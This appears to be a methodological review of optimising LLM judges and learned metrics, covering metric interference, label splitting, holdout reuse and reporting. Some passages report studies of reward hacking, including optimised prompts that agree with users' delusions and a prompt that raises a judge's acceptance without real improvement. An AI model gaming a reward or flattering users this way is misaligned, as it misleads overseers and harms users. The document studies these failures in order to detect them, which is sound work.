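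Landesberg (2026) tested how well GPT-5, acting as a judge, could pick the best of four answers to each of 5,000 prompts in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*. The judge's scores had an overall correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, but the correlation among answers to the same prompt was only 0.27. Recovery was 21.0%. The judge found the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

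Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores. It follows that agreement within prompts contributed only about 0.06 of the overall 0.47:

0.27 × √(0.26 × 0.19) ≈ 0.06

The other 0.41 came from agreement about which prompts had better answers overall, which doesn't help in choosing between answers to the same prompt. Adding deliberately bad answers to the data raised the overall correlation to 0.82 without making the judge any better at comparing similar answers.

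Ties were a large part of the problem. The judge could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 values, and 67% of pairs of answers to the same prompt received equal scores. Landesberg therefore asked the judge to compare two answers directly. On 7,000 pairs, ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9% and recovery rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. These pairs included 500 easy ones, which inflate both recovery figures, but both methods were tested on the same pairs.

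Direct comparison didn't help in every test. Four answers make six pairs, so comparing them all takes more calls to the judge than scoring each answer once. When Landesberg accounted for the extra calls in a strict best-of-4 test, pairwise judging did worse than scoring each answer separately.

The choice of judge also mattered. On 500 of the prompts, GPT-5.2 had a within-prompt correlation of 0.70 and recovered 69.4%, compared with 0.23 and 18.6% for Llama-3.3-70B. Landesberg uses the stored reference scores as a stand-in for true quality, so a judge with high figures may not agree as closely with people.

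Many dev sets for optimised metrics contain only one output per prompt. These dev sets cannot measure within-prompt correlation, however many labels they have. A team that plans to use its metric for best-of-n needs labels for several outputs per prompt, preferably of similar quality.

### Metric interference in machine translation

Translation developers often use a metric to choose between candidate translations and then report scores on the same metric. *Adding Chocolate to Mint* (Pombal, Guerreiro et al., 2025) calls this metric interference. It studies minimum Bayes risk decoding, in which a system generates several translations and uses a metric to pick the one that agrees best with the others. The table shows average scores for English-to-Chinese translation with 20 candidates per sentence.

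| How the system chose its translation | COMET | BLEURT | XCOMET | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without a metric | 87.22 | 72.89 | 87.27 | 43.23 |
| With COMET | 88.38 | 72.55 | 87.95 | 39.75 |
| With BLEURT | 87.06 | 74.33 | 87.61 | 38.91 |

Each metric gave its highest score to the system that had used it. The second row's COMET score alone suggests an improvement that people would notice more than 90% of the time, according to a published conversion from metric scores to human preferences. But BLEURT fell slightly and chrF, which compares characters with a reference translation, fell by 3.5 points. The lower chrF does not prove that the translations were worse, because a good translation can use different words from the reference.

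The distortion was concentrated in about a third of the sentences, where COMET and chrF moved in opposite directions. On sentences where chrF did not change, COMET still rose by almost 2 points on average. A similar distortion appeared relative to human scores at the WMT conference in 2024, where a system that had used COMET ranked first in all 11 language pairs according to automatic metrics, but not according to human raters.

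The usual precaution is to score the system with a different metric. This works only if the two metrics do not share errors, and learned translation metrics are often trained on similar data. Choosing translations with BLEURT also distorted COMET scores, though less than BLEURT's own. Language-model judges were no safer. Using Prometheus 2 to choose Chinese-to-English translations raised its own average score from 3.54 to 4.06, while COMET and chrF scores both fell.

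Using a metric only to select training data caused milder problems. Each metric still favoured the model trained on data selected with it, but by most metrics the selected data was better than a random sample.

Pombal and colleagues propose a correction called MintAdjust. It trains a model to predict COMET scores from several other metrics, using translations that COMET did not help to choose. It then replaces the suspect COMET scores with the model's predictions. The method needs no human ratings, but the other metrics may be distorted too.

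MintAdjust improved only slightly on unadjusted COMET, scoring 0.8278 against 0.8277 on a measure of how well a metric reproduces human comparisons between systems. When only the best systems were compared, the scores were 0.685 and 0.678. XCOMET and MetricX, used alone, did no better than COMET. One version of MintAdjust reached 0.866, but it was the best of 18 versions compared on the same test data, so the winner's curse probably inflates that figure.

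### Judges inside search systems

A search engine can reorder its results with the same language-model judge that researchers use to grade it. *LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment* (2024) simulated this by using a judge called UMBRELA to reorder the results of real entries to a retrieval competition. It then graded the reordered results by NDCG, a measure of ranking quality on which 1 is perfect. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 with UMBRELA's relevance labels, but between 0.68 and 0.72 with human labels.

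The order of the systems changed as well. Among the top 60, the judge and the human labels ranked 18% of pairs differently. This is close to a worst case, because every system used the same judge that graded it. But *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) reports that one of the real entries, a system with a built-in judge, scored 0.81 under the automatic labels and 0.63 under human ones.

Reordering search results with an LLM judge improves them by human standards. In *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component*, Dietz argues that this success spoils the evaluation. Researchers first confirm that a judge agrees with people on current systems. Developers then build similar judges into their systems because doing so improves results. Soon the leaderboard contains mostly systems that share the judge's errors, and it ranks them partly by how closely they imitate the judge. Dietz compares this to defining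 the relevant documents as the top 20 results of BM25, a classic keyword-search method, which would give BM25 a perfect score even though it isn't a perfect search engine.

Dietz doubts that better automatic judges can solve the problem, because developers can build anything used in an evaluator into a system, including a panel of several judges. Only human judgement cannot be built in, so every evaluation cycle should include human judgements of the current systems. These judgements need to be fresh because developers can also train systems on old human labels.

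### Searching for prompts against a judge

Prompt optimisers can tune a system's instructions to score well with an LLM judge, and the choice of judge affects how well the tuned instructions generalise. In *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization*, Elganayni, Chen and colleagues (2026) optimised prompts for answering Swiss law exam questions. They ran each optimisation twice, once with feedback from a lenient judge (Qwen3-32B) and once with feedback from a strict one (DeepSeek-V3). Both judges then scored the optimised prompts on 2,541 test questions.

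Elganayni and colleagues emphasise that prompts tuned to the lenient judge gained more under the strict judge than prompts tuned to the strict judge gained under the lenient one, for example 12.06 points against 5.77. Those gains are on different judges' scales, and the strict judge's lower starting scores leave more room to improve, so it is fairer to compare the two kinds of prompt under the same judge.

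| Model answering | Strict judge: prompt tuned to lenient | Strict judge: prompt tuned to strict | Lenient judge: prompt tuned to lenient | Lenient judge: prompt tuned to strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | +7.17 | +3.40 | +5.45 | +2.31 |
| Qwen3-32B | +3.50 | +2.79 | +4.20 | +1.00 |
| gpt-oss-120b | +3.92 | +4.72 | +6.51 | +3.21 |
| Qwen3-235B | +12.06 | +5.97 | +6.74 | +5.77 |

Prompts tuned to the lenient judge did better in seven of the eight comparisons, including three of the four under the strict judge. This may be because the lenient judge's feedback led to prompts with general advice about structuring an answer, while the strict judge's feedback led to prompts with narrow rules, such as which articles of the Swiss criminal code to avoid in a defamation case.

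But strictness may not be the cause, since the study had only one judge of each kind and the two judges differ in other ways. Each search also ran with a single random seed. No lawyer graded the answers, so the gains could partly reflect preferences that the judges share.

Other studies could check the results against facts. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a prompt search raised a judge's acceptance rate for a code reviewer's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt had adopted wording that made the judge more likely to accept the explanations, but the reviewer was no more precise at finding defects.

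*Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects* (2026) tested a program that generates hypotheses about machine-learning benchmarks, and researchers can look up which of these are true. After optimisation for a judge's ratings, the share of true hypotheses fell by more than a fifth for all three models that wrote them. There had been a warning sign in 72 earlier runs, where the judge's novelty ratings were higher when the hypotheses were less plausible (a correlation of −0.58). A second judge also found the optimised hypotheses more novel, but rated their quality lower.

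Reading an optimised prompt can reveal reward hacking, in which a system raises its score in ways that lower true quality. Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, ran GEPA on three tasks with deliberately flawed rewards, one of which favoured agreeing with some users' delusions. When a prompt caused frequent reward hacking, it usually described the behaviour in plain words. Models trained by reinforcement learning on the same rewards mentioned it less consistently in their written reasoning. Deleting the reward-hacking instructions from the prompts lowered the flawed reward and raised the true one.

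The conditions favoured this result. Biddulph and Carroll chose shortcuts that a model can take without any written reasoning, and in most runs they told the optimiser to look for them. The model that removed the lines also knew which behaviour to remove. A team that does not know its metric's flaws would have to recognise them in the prompt. Reading the prompt is also less useful against chance fitting. Mitra and Mahmud's hearsay prompt looked like sound legal procedure, but its gain disappeared on test items.

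### An induced metric that improved an agent

Optimising against a learned metric can also work. Ryan and colleagues successfully tuned an airline-service agent to a metric from AutoMetrics, using tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents use software tools to help simulated customers. To get labels for the metric, they ran the agent eight times on each of 25 training tasks and recorded whether each run completed the task. The table compares the tuned agent with the original and with one tuned to the true task result.

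| Target of the optimisation | Accuracy on 25 test tasks |
|---|---|
| None (original agent) | 0.60 |
| True task result | 0.68 ± 0.11 |
| AutoMetrics | 0.72 ± 0.06 |

The accuracies are true task results, so the improvement is not just a higher metric score. The gain over the original agent was statistically significant across five trials, but the lead of one task in 25 over optimising against the true task result was not. The margins also reflect variation between trials on the same tasks. With 25 tasks, the choice of tasks alone gives each accuracy a standard error of about 0.09. A metric that was a slightly worse target than the true result could easily have come out ahead.

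The judges explain their scores, whereas a true result shows the optimiser only whether the agent succeeded. These explanations may have made the prompt easier to improve, which could be why the judges were able to match true results.

The 200 labelled runs came from 25 tasks, and the settings allowed little variation between repeats, so they contained less information than 200 independent runs would have. The optimisation was also fairly mild, since it changed only the agent's prompt and stopped after 2,000 runs. Training the agent's parameters on the same metric would be a stronger form of optimisation and could produce behaviour that the metric overrates.

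## How should labels be divided and the search limited?

Before a search begins, the team has to decide how many labels to use for proposing changes, how many for choosing between candidates, and how many to hold out for measuring the result.

### A three-way split of 200 labels

Suppose a person has marked 200 outputs as pass or fail. A reasonable division is 60 labels for proposing changes, 60 for choosing between candidates and 80 for a final test:

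1. Divide the labels before writing any prompts. Store the final 80 where neither the optimiser nor the people editing prompts can read them.
2. Let the optimiser read the 60 proposing labels, with the outputs and the judge's mistakes.
3. Score every candidate on all 60 choosing labels, but give the optimiser only the total scores. A prompt writer that reads these items can fit them directly, as RFDPO's could.
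4. Pick one candidate and fix everything that affects its verdicts, including the judge model, the temperature and the pass mark.
5. Run that candidate and the starting prompt on the 80 final labels once, and report the result whatever it is.

If the team dislikes the result and revises the prompt, it needs new labels for another final test.

With 80 final labels and an accuracy of 0.80, the standard error is √(0.80 × 0.20/80) = 0.045, so the 95% interval is about ±0.09, or 0.71 to 0.89. Narrowing it to ±0.05 would take about 246 labels.

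The table compares ways to divide 140 labels after setting aside another 60 for proposing changes. It assumes ten candidate judges with independent errors, whose true accuracies average 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.03. The gain is the chosen judge's true accuracy minus 0.80.

| Labels for choosing | Labels for the final test | Expected gain | 95% interval in the final test |
|---|---|---|---|
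| 20 | 120 | 0.015 | ±0.07 |
| 60 | 80 | 0.023 | ±0.09 |
| 100 | 40 | 0.028 | ±0.12 |
| 140 | 0 | 0.031 | no final test |

Moving all 80 final labels into the choosing set would improve the chosen judge by less than 0.01, and the team would lose its only unbiased estimate.

### Cross-validation for smaller sets

With only 40 labels, the same proportions leave 16 for the final test, which gives an interval of ±0.20. Cross-validation needs no separate final set because it uses every label for both building and testing, at different times. In the five-fold version, the team divides the labels into five parts, builds a metric on four, tests it on the fifth, and repeats this until every part has been used for testing.

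This works well for a single method. But if the team compares many settings and keeps the one with the best average, the winner's curse applies again. *Bootstrapping the out-of-sample predictions for efficient and accurate cross-validation* warns against reporting that average as the chosen setting's performance, particularly with fewer than a few hundred samples.

Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, tested a remedy called nested cross-validation, which runs the whole search within each round of cross-validation. A team with 200 labels and five rounds would set aside 40 labels, run the search on the other 160, and test the winning metric on the 40. Each of the other four rounds would set aside a different 40 labels and produce its own winner, so every label is used for testing once. The team would then run the search on all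 200 labels to get the metric it will use.

The average of the five results estimates how well the search procedure does with 160 labels. It does not measure the final metric, which has not been tested on fresh labels. *Optimal classifier selection and negative bias in error rate estimation* notes that the average combines results from different chosen settings. This matters little if every search finds much the same metric, but prompt optimisers often find different ones, as SPEAR's uneven results on job locations showed. Nested cross-validation also requires six searches instead of one.

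Confidence intervals from cross-validation are often too narrow. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, explain that the results of different rounds are correlated because each data point is used for both training and testing. They propose a better way to estimate the variance, and also call it nested cross-validation. It repeats the entire cross-validation many times, so it is better suited to fitting regression weights than to searching for prompts.

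Cross-fitting uses the same rotation to get unbiased scores for the labelled outputs. The team builds five judges, each on four fifths of the labels, and scores each output with the judge built without its label. Comparing these scores with the labels estimates the average accuracy of the five judges. The estimate applies if the team keeps using all five, for example by assigning each new output to one of them at random, but not if it replaces them with a sixth judge built on all the labels.

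If the judges come from a fixed, ready-made list, a team can use a method that takes less computation than repeated searches. The team stores every judge's verdict on every labelled example, draws a random sample of the examples with replacement, picks the best judge on that sample, and scores it on the examples that the sample missed. The average score over a thousand such draws estimates the accuracy of a judge chosen this way. The method fails if an optimiser has read the labels and written prompts to fit them, because the examples missed by a draw have then already influenced the prompts.

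### Keeping near-copies together

Suppose four chatbots answered the same 50 questions, giving 200 labelled answers. If a random split puts some answers to a question in the final test set and others outside it, a judge prompt that contains the solution to that question will do well in the final test without being any better on new questions. The team should divide the questions rather than the answers, for example into 15, 15 and 20, which again gives 60, 60 and 80 labels.

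Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, divided tasks by topic so that no topic appeared in more than one set. They used GEPA to rewrite the prompts of an agent that searches a collection of news articles and writes reports with citations. Several tasks could come from one article, so they grouped tasks by article and assigned whole groups to the test set first, then validation, then training. The test set had 500 tasks on 254 topics, while the validation and training sets each had 24 tasks on 12 topics.

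Lumer and colleagues also wrote 96 new questions about the training articles to test the effect of sharing topics. The optimised prompts improved the agent's score by 0.112 on these questions, compared with 0.079 on the test set. The difference is about one standard error, so shared topics may have had little effect here. They expect more memorisation in narrow domains where the same names and facts recur.

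The right way to group the labels depends on what the team wants to claim. Dividing them by question tests whether the judge works on the same four chatbots' answers to new questions. To test it on a new chatbot as well, the team would have to keep one chatbot's answers out of the search. Building the judge on three chatbots' answers to 30 questions uses 90 labels and leaves only 20 for testing the new chatbot on new questions. Another 60 can test the familiar chatbots on new questions, and 30 can test the new chatbot on familiar questions.

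Grouped labels also carry less information than the same number of independent ones. If the judge's errors on answers to the same question correlate at 0.3, 80 labels from 20 questions are equivalent to about 80/(1 + 3 × 0.3) = 42 independent labels, so the interval in the final test widens from ±0.09 to ±0.12.

### Consulting a holdout set more than once

Teams often want to check progress against held-out labels during a search. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, designed an algorithm called Thresholdout that allows many checks by revealing very little in each. Applied to judges, it works as follows:

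1. The team submits a judge, and the program computes its accuracy on the training labels and on the holdout labels.
2. The program adds random noise to a preset threshold and compares the gap between the two accuracies with the result.
3. If the gap is smaller, the program returns the training accuracy. The team learns only that the holdout accuracy is similar.
4. If the gap is larger, the program returns the holdout accuracy with some noise added, and deducts one from a budget.
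5. When the budget reaches zero, the program stops answering.

With a threshold of 0.05, if a judge scores 0.90 on the training labels and 0.87 on the holdout labels, the reported score would usually be 0.90. If it scores 0.98 and 0.80, the reported score would be near 0.80, and the budget would shrink.

The noise comes from differential privacy, a method of releasing statistics that hardly depend on any single record. If no answer depends much on one label, a search cannot combine many answers to reconstruct the labels.

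Dwork and colleagues tried this on data with 10,000 random features and coin-toss labels, using 10,000 training items and 10,000 holdout items. They selected up to 500 features that correlated with the labels in both sets and built a classifier from them. On an ordinary holdout set, the classifier appeared to be over 63% accurate, but its true accuracy was 50%. Thresholdout prevented this overfitting and estimated the accuracy to within its threshold of 0.04.

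The mathematical guarantee requires far more labels. Under the theorem, a team needs about 1.1 million holdout labels to check 20 judges with every answer correct to within 0.10, 95% confidence and a budget of one. If the 20 judges are fixed in advance, the team needs about 335 under a standard bound (Hoeffding's inequality). Dwork and colleagues did not intend the values in their proof for direct use, and their experiment used less noise than the proof requires.

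Even if we set the guarantee aside, Thresholdout does not work well with 100 labels. If the training and holdout sets have 100 labels each and the judge's true accuracy is 0.80, the gap between the two observed accuracies has a standard error of 0.057. The gap would exceed a threshold of 0.04 by chance almost half the time, which would soon use up the budget. A threshold of 0.11 would avoid most false alarms but miss a real gap of 0.08.

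Dwork and colleagues' other algorithm, SparseValidate, answers only yes or no and limits the number of failed checks. By their bound, 100 labels allow 20 checks, one of which may fail, if the team tolerates errors of up to 0.20. That tolerance is too large to detect most of the gaps reported for judge prompts, but the same reasoning is useful on a small scale. Three yes-or-no answers can lead a search to at most eight different final judges. The upward bias on the holdout set is then roughly the bias from picking the best of eight judges, or about 0.06 for 100 labels and an accuracy of 0.80. A team could therefore ask a few questions such as "Is the accuracy above 0.75?" without making the holdout set useless.

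The Ladder, which Blum and Hardt designed for competition leaderboards, shows a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score, so entrants learn nothing from small fluctuations. Their theorem requires nearly 30,000 labels to keep the error to at most 0.10 with 95% confidence over 20 submissions. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of labels required grows in proportion to the number of accounts an entrant holds and with the inverse cube of the error, so halving the error takes about eight times as many labels.

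One version of the Ladder calculates its margin from the data and could help a search with 100 labels, though without a guarantee. It accepts an improvement only if it exceeds one standard error of the difference between the two candidates on the same items. For pass or fail verdicts, the net number corrected must exceed roughly the square root of the number changed. A revision that corrects ten verdicts and spoils four passes, because its net gain of 6 exceeds √14 ≈ 3.7. One that corrects five and spoils three fails, because its net gain of 2 is below √8 ≈ 2.8. When Blum and Hardt applied this version to 1,785 real submissions scored on 3,600 labels, the rankings barely changed.

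Thresholdout and the Ladder only control the information a search gets from scores, so they give no protection if the optimiser can read the holdout items and their labels.

### Rolling back to the best dev score

Many optimisers score each revised prompt on the labels used to choose between prompts, and return to the previous prompt if the score falls. The final score on those labels therefore cannot be lower than the starting score. The optimiser can still overfit to them, because it keeps revisions that score higher by chance as well as those that are real improvements.

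Suppose a revision changes the judge's verdict on six of the 60 choosing labels but does not make the judge better overall, so each change is equally likely to correct a verdict or spoil one. The score still rises with probability 22/64, or 34%, so the optimiser accepts about a third of such revisions as improvements. When the score rises, the average increase is 2.7 labels, or 0.045.

Lumer and colleagues measured a gain of 0.202 on the validation tasks but only 0.079 on the test tasks, even though GEPA had rejected two later candidates for scoring worse. A stricter rule that never allows validation accuracy to fall does not solve the problem either, because it limits overfitting mainly by preventing change. In *TextReg*, an experiment on prompt optimisation, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that this rule allowed at most three of 12 updates on a set of arithmetic problems, so the prompts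 stayed close to where they started.

### Limiting what the search can write

Trying fewer candidates reduces the winner's curse, at little cost if the candidates are similar in quality. A team can also limit the prompts themselves. Fu and colleagues argue that optimised prompts work poorly on new kinds of problem when they are both long and full of narrow rules. They express the aim as

minimise: training error + λ × length × (1 − average scope)

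Scope is the share of cases to which a rule applies, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Since no program can measure scope directly, *TextReg* approximates the penalty with a language model. Before each rewrite, the model classifies proposed corrections as general rules, patches for particular cases or changes of style, and discards the last two kinds. It also keeps a list of accepted rules and gives more weight to corrections that recur. If a rewrite makes the prompt more than 20% longer or its rules narrower, *TextReg* adds an instruction to shorten or generalise it in the next rewrite.

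Fu and colleagues optimised prompts on logic puzzles with three objects and tested them on puzzles with five or seven. The table gives accuracy averaged over four small language models. The comparison methods are all versions of the optimiser TextGrad.

| Method | Deduction, 5 objects | Deduction, 7 objects | Tracking, 5 objects | Tracking, 7 objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextGrad | 49.8% | 46.1% | 59.4% | 57.7% |
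| TextGrad with a length penalty | 54.8% | 48.5% | 60.2% | 58.6% |
| TextGrad with more model calls | 54.9% | 50.1% | 63.0% | 63.6% |
| TextReg | 56.9% | 51.5% | 68.4% | 64.1% |

*TextReg* did best on all four tests, but it makes about twice as many calls to the optimising model as ordinary TextGrad. Giving TextGrad a similar number of calls produced about two thirds of the average improvement. The length penalty produced about a third, so prompt length was only part of the problem.

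The results also apply mainly to harder versions of a task. On new three-object puzzles, *TextReg* was about two points less accurate than TextGrad on average. A team that will use its judge only on the kind of output it was optimised on may therefore gain nothing from this method. Fu and colleagues also did not test it on judge prompts.

Their intermediate results give some support for early stopping. Over 12 steps, TextGrad's prompts grew from 41 to 351 tokens (words or parts of words). Accuracy on the seven-object puzzles was 42.0% at the start, 43.0% after three steps and 39.8% at the end. *TextReg* peaked at 48.6% after six steps and finished at 47.0%. These differences are small, and a team can only find the best stopping point by checking fresh labels, which would then no longer be fresh. Fixing a small number of rounds in advance is simpler.

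A ban on quoting labelled items makes prompts shorter and easier to check, but it may not improve agreement. Nearly half of the winning prompt in the deep-research study was a list of training questions and answers, yet the list did not increase the reward even on those questions. RFDPO had a similar ban and still lost its gains on hearsay cases. Lumer and colleagues suggest deducting points for words that a prompt shares with the training questions, but they did not test this.

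### A guarantee for short prompts

Statistical theory gives another reason to prefer short prompts. Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, use a PAC-Bayes bound, which limits a prompt's true error according to how probable the prompt was before anyone saw the labels. For a single prompt, the version in their experiments is

true error ≤ e + √(2eK/m) + 2K/m, where K = −ln P + ln(2√m/δ)

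Here e is the error on m labelled examples, δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails, and P is the probability that a language model assigns to the prompt's text. Long or unusual prompts have a low P, which makes K large and the bound weak. The bound covers all possible prompts at once, so it still holds when an optimiser has used the labels to choose the prompt. The model that supplies P may receive a description of the task, but no information learned from those labels.

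Madras and colleagues used 150 to 300 examples to optimise prompts for detecting hate speech, a yes-or-no task much like a judge's. One search maximised accuracy, and others minimised the bound.

| Prompt | ln P | Training error | Test error | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | −26.9 | 0.175 | 0.145 | 1.497 |
| Optimised for accuracy | −83.3 | 0.087 | 0.141 | 1.63 |
| Optimised for the bound | −17.4 | 0.131 | 0.112 | 0.468 |

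The prompt with the best bound was "Is this hate speech?" The prompt optimised for accuracy was a long sentence listing protected characteristics, and its error rose from 0.087 in training to 0.141 in testing. This pattern fits the theory, but the 95% intervals of all the test errors overlap.

A bound of 0.468 is also far above the measured test error of 0.112. With 60 labels, the same short prompt would have a bound above 1, which is uninformative. A detailed rubric might have a ln P of −500, and with a dev-set error of 0.10 it would need about 27,000 labels to guarantee a true error below 0.20. For a team with 200 labels, a final test on 80 of them is far more informative than the bound, although the formula can still serve as a penalty during the search.

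### Searching thousands of judges cheaply

Salinas, Swelam and Hutter (2025), in *Tuning LLM Judge Design Decisions for 1/1000 of the Cost*, compared 4,480 judges. The judges were combinations of 80 prompts, seven language models, four temperatures and two ways of showing each pair of answers (in one order, or in both orders with the results averaged). The labels came from Chatbot Arena, where people compare two chatbots' answers to the same request.

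To save computing, they dropped weak judges in stages, selecting for both agreement with people and low cost. All 4,480 judges scored 400 comparisons, the best 1,200 scored 1,200 comparisons, and the best 400 scored 3,548. This required at most 4.7 million verdicts, compared with 15.9 million for testing every judge on every comparison. They estimated that the search cost about $2,000, and that scoring the same judges with the methods of two popular benchmarks would cost about $2 million.

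Before the search, the researchers randomly set aside another 3,000 comparisons, which they used only to test the best small, medium and large judges from the final stage. The large judge agreed with people on 49% of these comparisons, about the same as the existing Arena-Hard judge (50%), and cost less than half as much. Always choosing the longer answer gave 42% agreement. Guessing gave 33%, because ties were also possible.

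Selection bias was probably small in this study, since the standard error on 3,548 comparisons is only about 0.008. Dropping judges in stages reduces computation but not the number of labels needed, so it is less useful to a team with few labels. If a team had 60 labels for choosing a judge and used a ninth of them in the first stage, it would eliminate judges using only six or seven outputs. It should score every candidate on all 60, but it can still test only the finalists on the held-out labels, as the study did.

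### When holding labels back costs too much

The main objection to reserving labels for a final set is that they could have improved the metric. *Reliable estimation of prediction errors for QSAR models under model uncertainty*, a study of models that predict the properties of chemicals, shows the trade-off in cross-validation. When each round left out 40% of the data, selection bias still made the selected model's error look too low. When each round left out 80%, the error looked too high because so little data remained for building the models.

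The objection is strongest when agreement is still rising quickly with the number of labels. AutoMetrics improved up to about 80 labels, so a team with 90 would probably lose some agreement by holding back 40. In that case, nested cross-validation is a better choice if the team can run the extra searches.

Using every label also makes sense when little depends on the score. If a team uses a judge only to choose which conversations a person reads first, it may want the best available judge even without knowing its exact accuracy. A team can use every label if new ones arrive every month, because the next batch can serve as the final test. Choosing between only two or three ready-made judges introduces little selection bias, so the team has less need for a separate test set.

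The objection is weak when an optimiser has rewritten a prompt many times and the team will use the score to decide whether the judge can replace human raters. The extra labels would probably improve the judge only slightly, while the dev score could be too high by 0.10 or more. After the final test, the team could add the 80 labels to the rest and search again, but the result would be untested. The risk is modest for regression weights, which usually change little when labels are added. If a prompt optimiser's results vary widely between runs, keeping the prompt that passed the test is safer.

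## How should the scores of an optimised metric be reported and corrected?

After the final test, a team usually publishes how well its metric agrees with human judgements, and then the scores the metric gives to various systems, both of which overfitting can distort.

### What to state about the metric

Suppose a team has optimised a judge that passes or fails chatbot answers, and has tested it on 200 fresh labels. A report with these invented figures would let a reader assess the judge:

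| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Candidate pool | 120 prompts from three optimiser runs, two of which the team discarded |
| Labels used at each step | 60 for proposing changes, 60 for choosing a prompt, 200 for one final test |
| Accuracy on the choosing labels | 0.92 |
| Accuracy on fresh labels | 0.78 (95% interval 0.72 to 0.83), with a kappa of 0.51 |
| Starting prompt on the same fresh labels | 0.74 |
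| Errors of each kind | The judge passed 42 of the 48 answers that people passed, and failed 114 of the 152 that people failed |
| Agreement between two people on the fresh items | 0.86 |
| Fixed settings | Judge model and version, temperature, pass mark, source and date of the labels |

The number of candidate metrics tried helps a reader estimate how much the winner's curse has inflated the dev score. This count includes candidates from discarded runs, because each run gave the team another chance of a lucky result.

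Accuracy alone does not show how far the judge's pass rates are off. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, prove that a judge with 90% accuracy can overstate or understate a system's pass rate by as much as 10 percentage points, depending on which kind of error it makes. The judge in the example wrongly passed 38 of the 200 answers and wrongly failed 6, so it overstated the pass rate by 32 answers, or 16 percentage points. *AMA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of memory in AI agents, reports both error counts for its judge in a table comparing the judge's verdicts with human labels on 300 answers. All 300 came from one model, GPT-5.2, so the judge's error rates on other models' answers could differ.

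A judge's agreement with people is easier to interpret alongside people's agreement with each other. For *SciIntBench* (2026), a test of whether models respect research-integrity norms, three annotators labelled 1,000 responses, 200 for each of five ways of phrasing a request. All three gave the same label to 88.3% of the responses. Agreement was lowest on covert requests, both among the annotators and between the annotators and the judges, so the judges' lower agreement there may be partly because those cases are harder to label.

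Agreement among human raters and agreement between the judge and people should be reported using the same measure. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) gives a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.73 between human raters and a correlation of 0.84 between the judge and people. The higher second figure doesn't mean that the judge agrees with people better than they agree with each other, because the measures differ and averaging several raters removes some of their noise. It is also useful to report agreement separately for good and bad behaviours. When the judge and the raters in the same study marked which good behaviours they had seen, the judge's F1 against the human majority was 0.69, but for bad behaviours it was only 0.11.

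A metric should be checked again when it is applied to a new system. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) replaced one of its test models with a newer release, Sonnet 5.5, and labelled 21 of the new model's responses. The judge agreed with the paper's labels on whether a response reported its assumptions in 18 of the 21 cases. Kappa was 0.668, compared with 0.868 and 0.828 on two earlier samples. Reporting the samples separately revealed a possible decline, but with only 21 responses the interval for accuracy runs from about 0.65 to 0.95, so the decline could be chance.

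### SIREN

In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang and colleagues propose a way to report the result of a search without relying on the winner's score. They call it SIREN, and for judge prompts it would work as follows:

1. When the search ends, the team freezes the shortlist of prompts that the search kept.
2. It runs every prompt on the shortlist on a separate pool of labelled items.
3. It splits the pool at random into two halves. Each prompt's accuracy on one half determines its weight, and the weights are then used to average the prompts' accuracies on the other half.
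4. It repeats this with ten random splits and averages the results.
5. It calculates how much each item contributed to the result, including its effect on the weights. A bootstrap then multiplies these contributions by random numbers, 2,000 times over, to estimate how much the result would vary with a different pool of items.

Because the bootstrap doesn't rerun the search, it takes little compute, but its interval doesn't cover the variation between searches.

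SIREN estimates how well a rule that picks a prompt from the shortlist at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(accuracy/τ), would do on fresh items. A smaller τ makes the rule favour the best prompts more strongly. If three prompts have accuracies of 0.85, 0.80 and 0.75, their probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9% with τ = 0.05. With τ = 1, the value in the main experiments, they are 35%, 33% and 32%, so SIREN reports a score close to the shortlist's plain average.

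Zhang and colleagues tuned eleven open-weight models on mathematics and law questions from MMLU-Pro, using random search and the optimisation library DSPy with four budgets each. The table of main results shows how far each reported score was, in percentage points, from the expected score of SIREN's rule. It also shows how often the reported score correctly indicated whether tuning had improved on the default prompt, as judged by the same rule.

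| Questions and search | Winner's score | SIREN | Winner correct | SIREN correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, random search | +3.06 | −0.01 | 21 of 44 | 42 of 44 |
| Mathematics, DSPy | +1.43 | −0.05 | 33 of 44 | 43 of 44 |
| Law, random search | +1.90 | +0.08 | 15 of 44 | 42 of 44 |
| Law, DSPy | +1.01 | −0.20 | 40 of 44 | 40 of 44 |

The winner's score looks much too high here, but the average prompt on the shortlist is irrelevant to a team that deploys the winner. Zhang and colleagues therefore also compared each method's estimate with the score that the method's own rule achieved on fresh data. The average error was 0.22 points for the winner's score and 0.24 for SIREN, and each gave the correct direction in 165 of 176 cases. The winner's curse was small because there were about 1,100 law questions.

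A simulation with 50 equally good candidates and 500 items isolates the winner's curse. The winner's score was 4.29 points too high on average. Its ordinary 95% interval contained the true value only 49% of the time, and lay above it every time it missed. SIREN's interval contained the true value 94% of the time.

If a team will deploy a single prompt, choosing that prompt first and testing it on fresh labels is simpler. SIREN is more useful for comparing whole searches, for example to find out whether a larger budget helps. Its theory assumes a large pool of items, so its intervals may be less reliable with 80 labels.

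### Correcting a pass rate for the judge's errors

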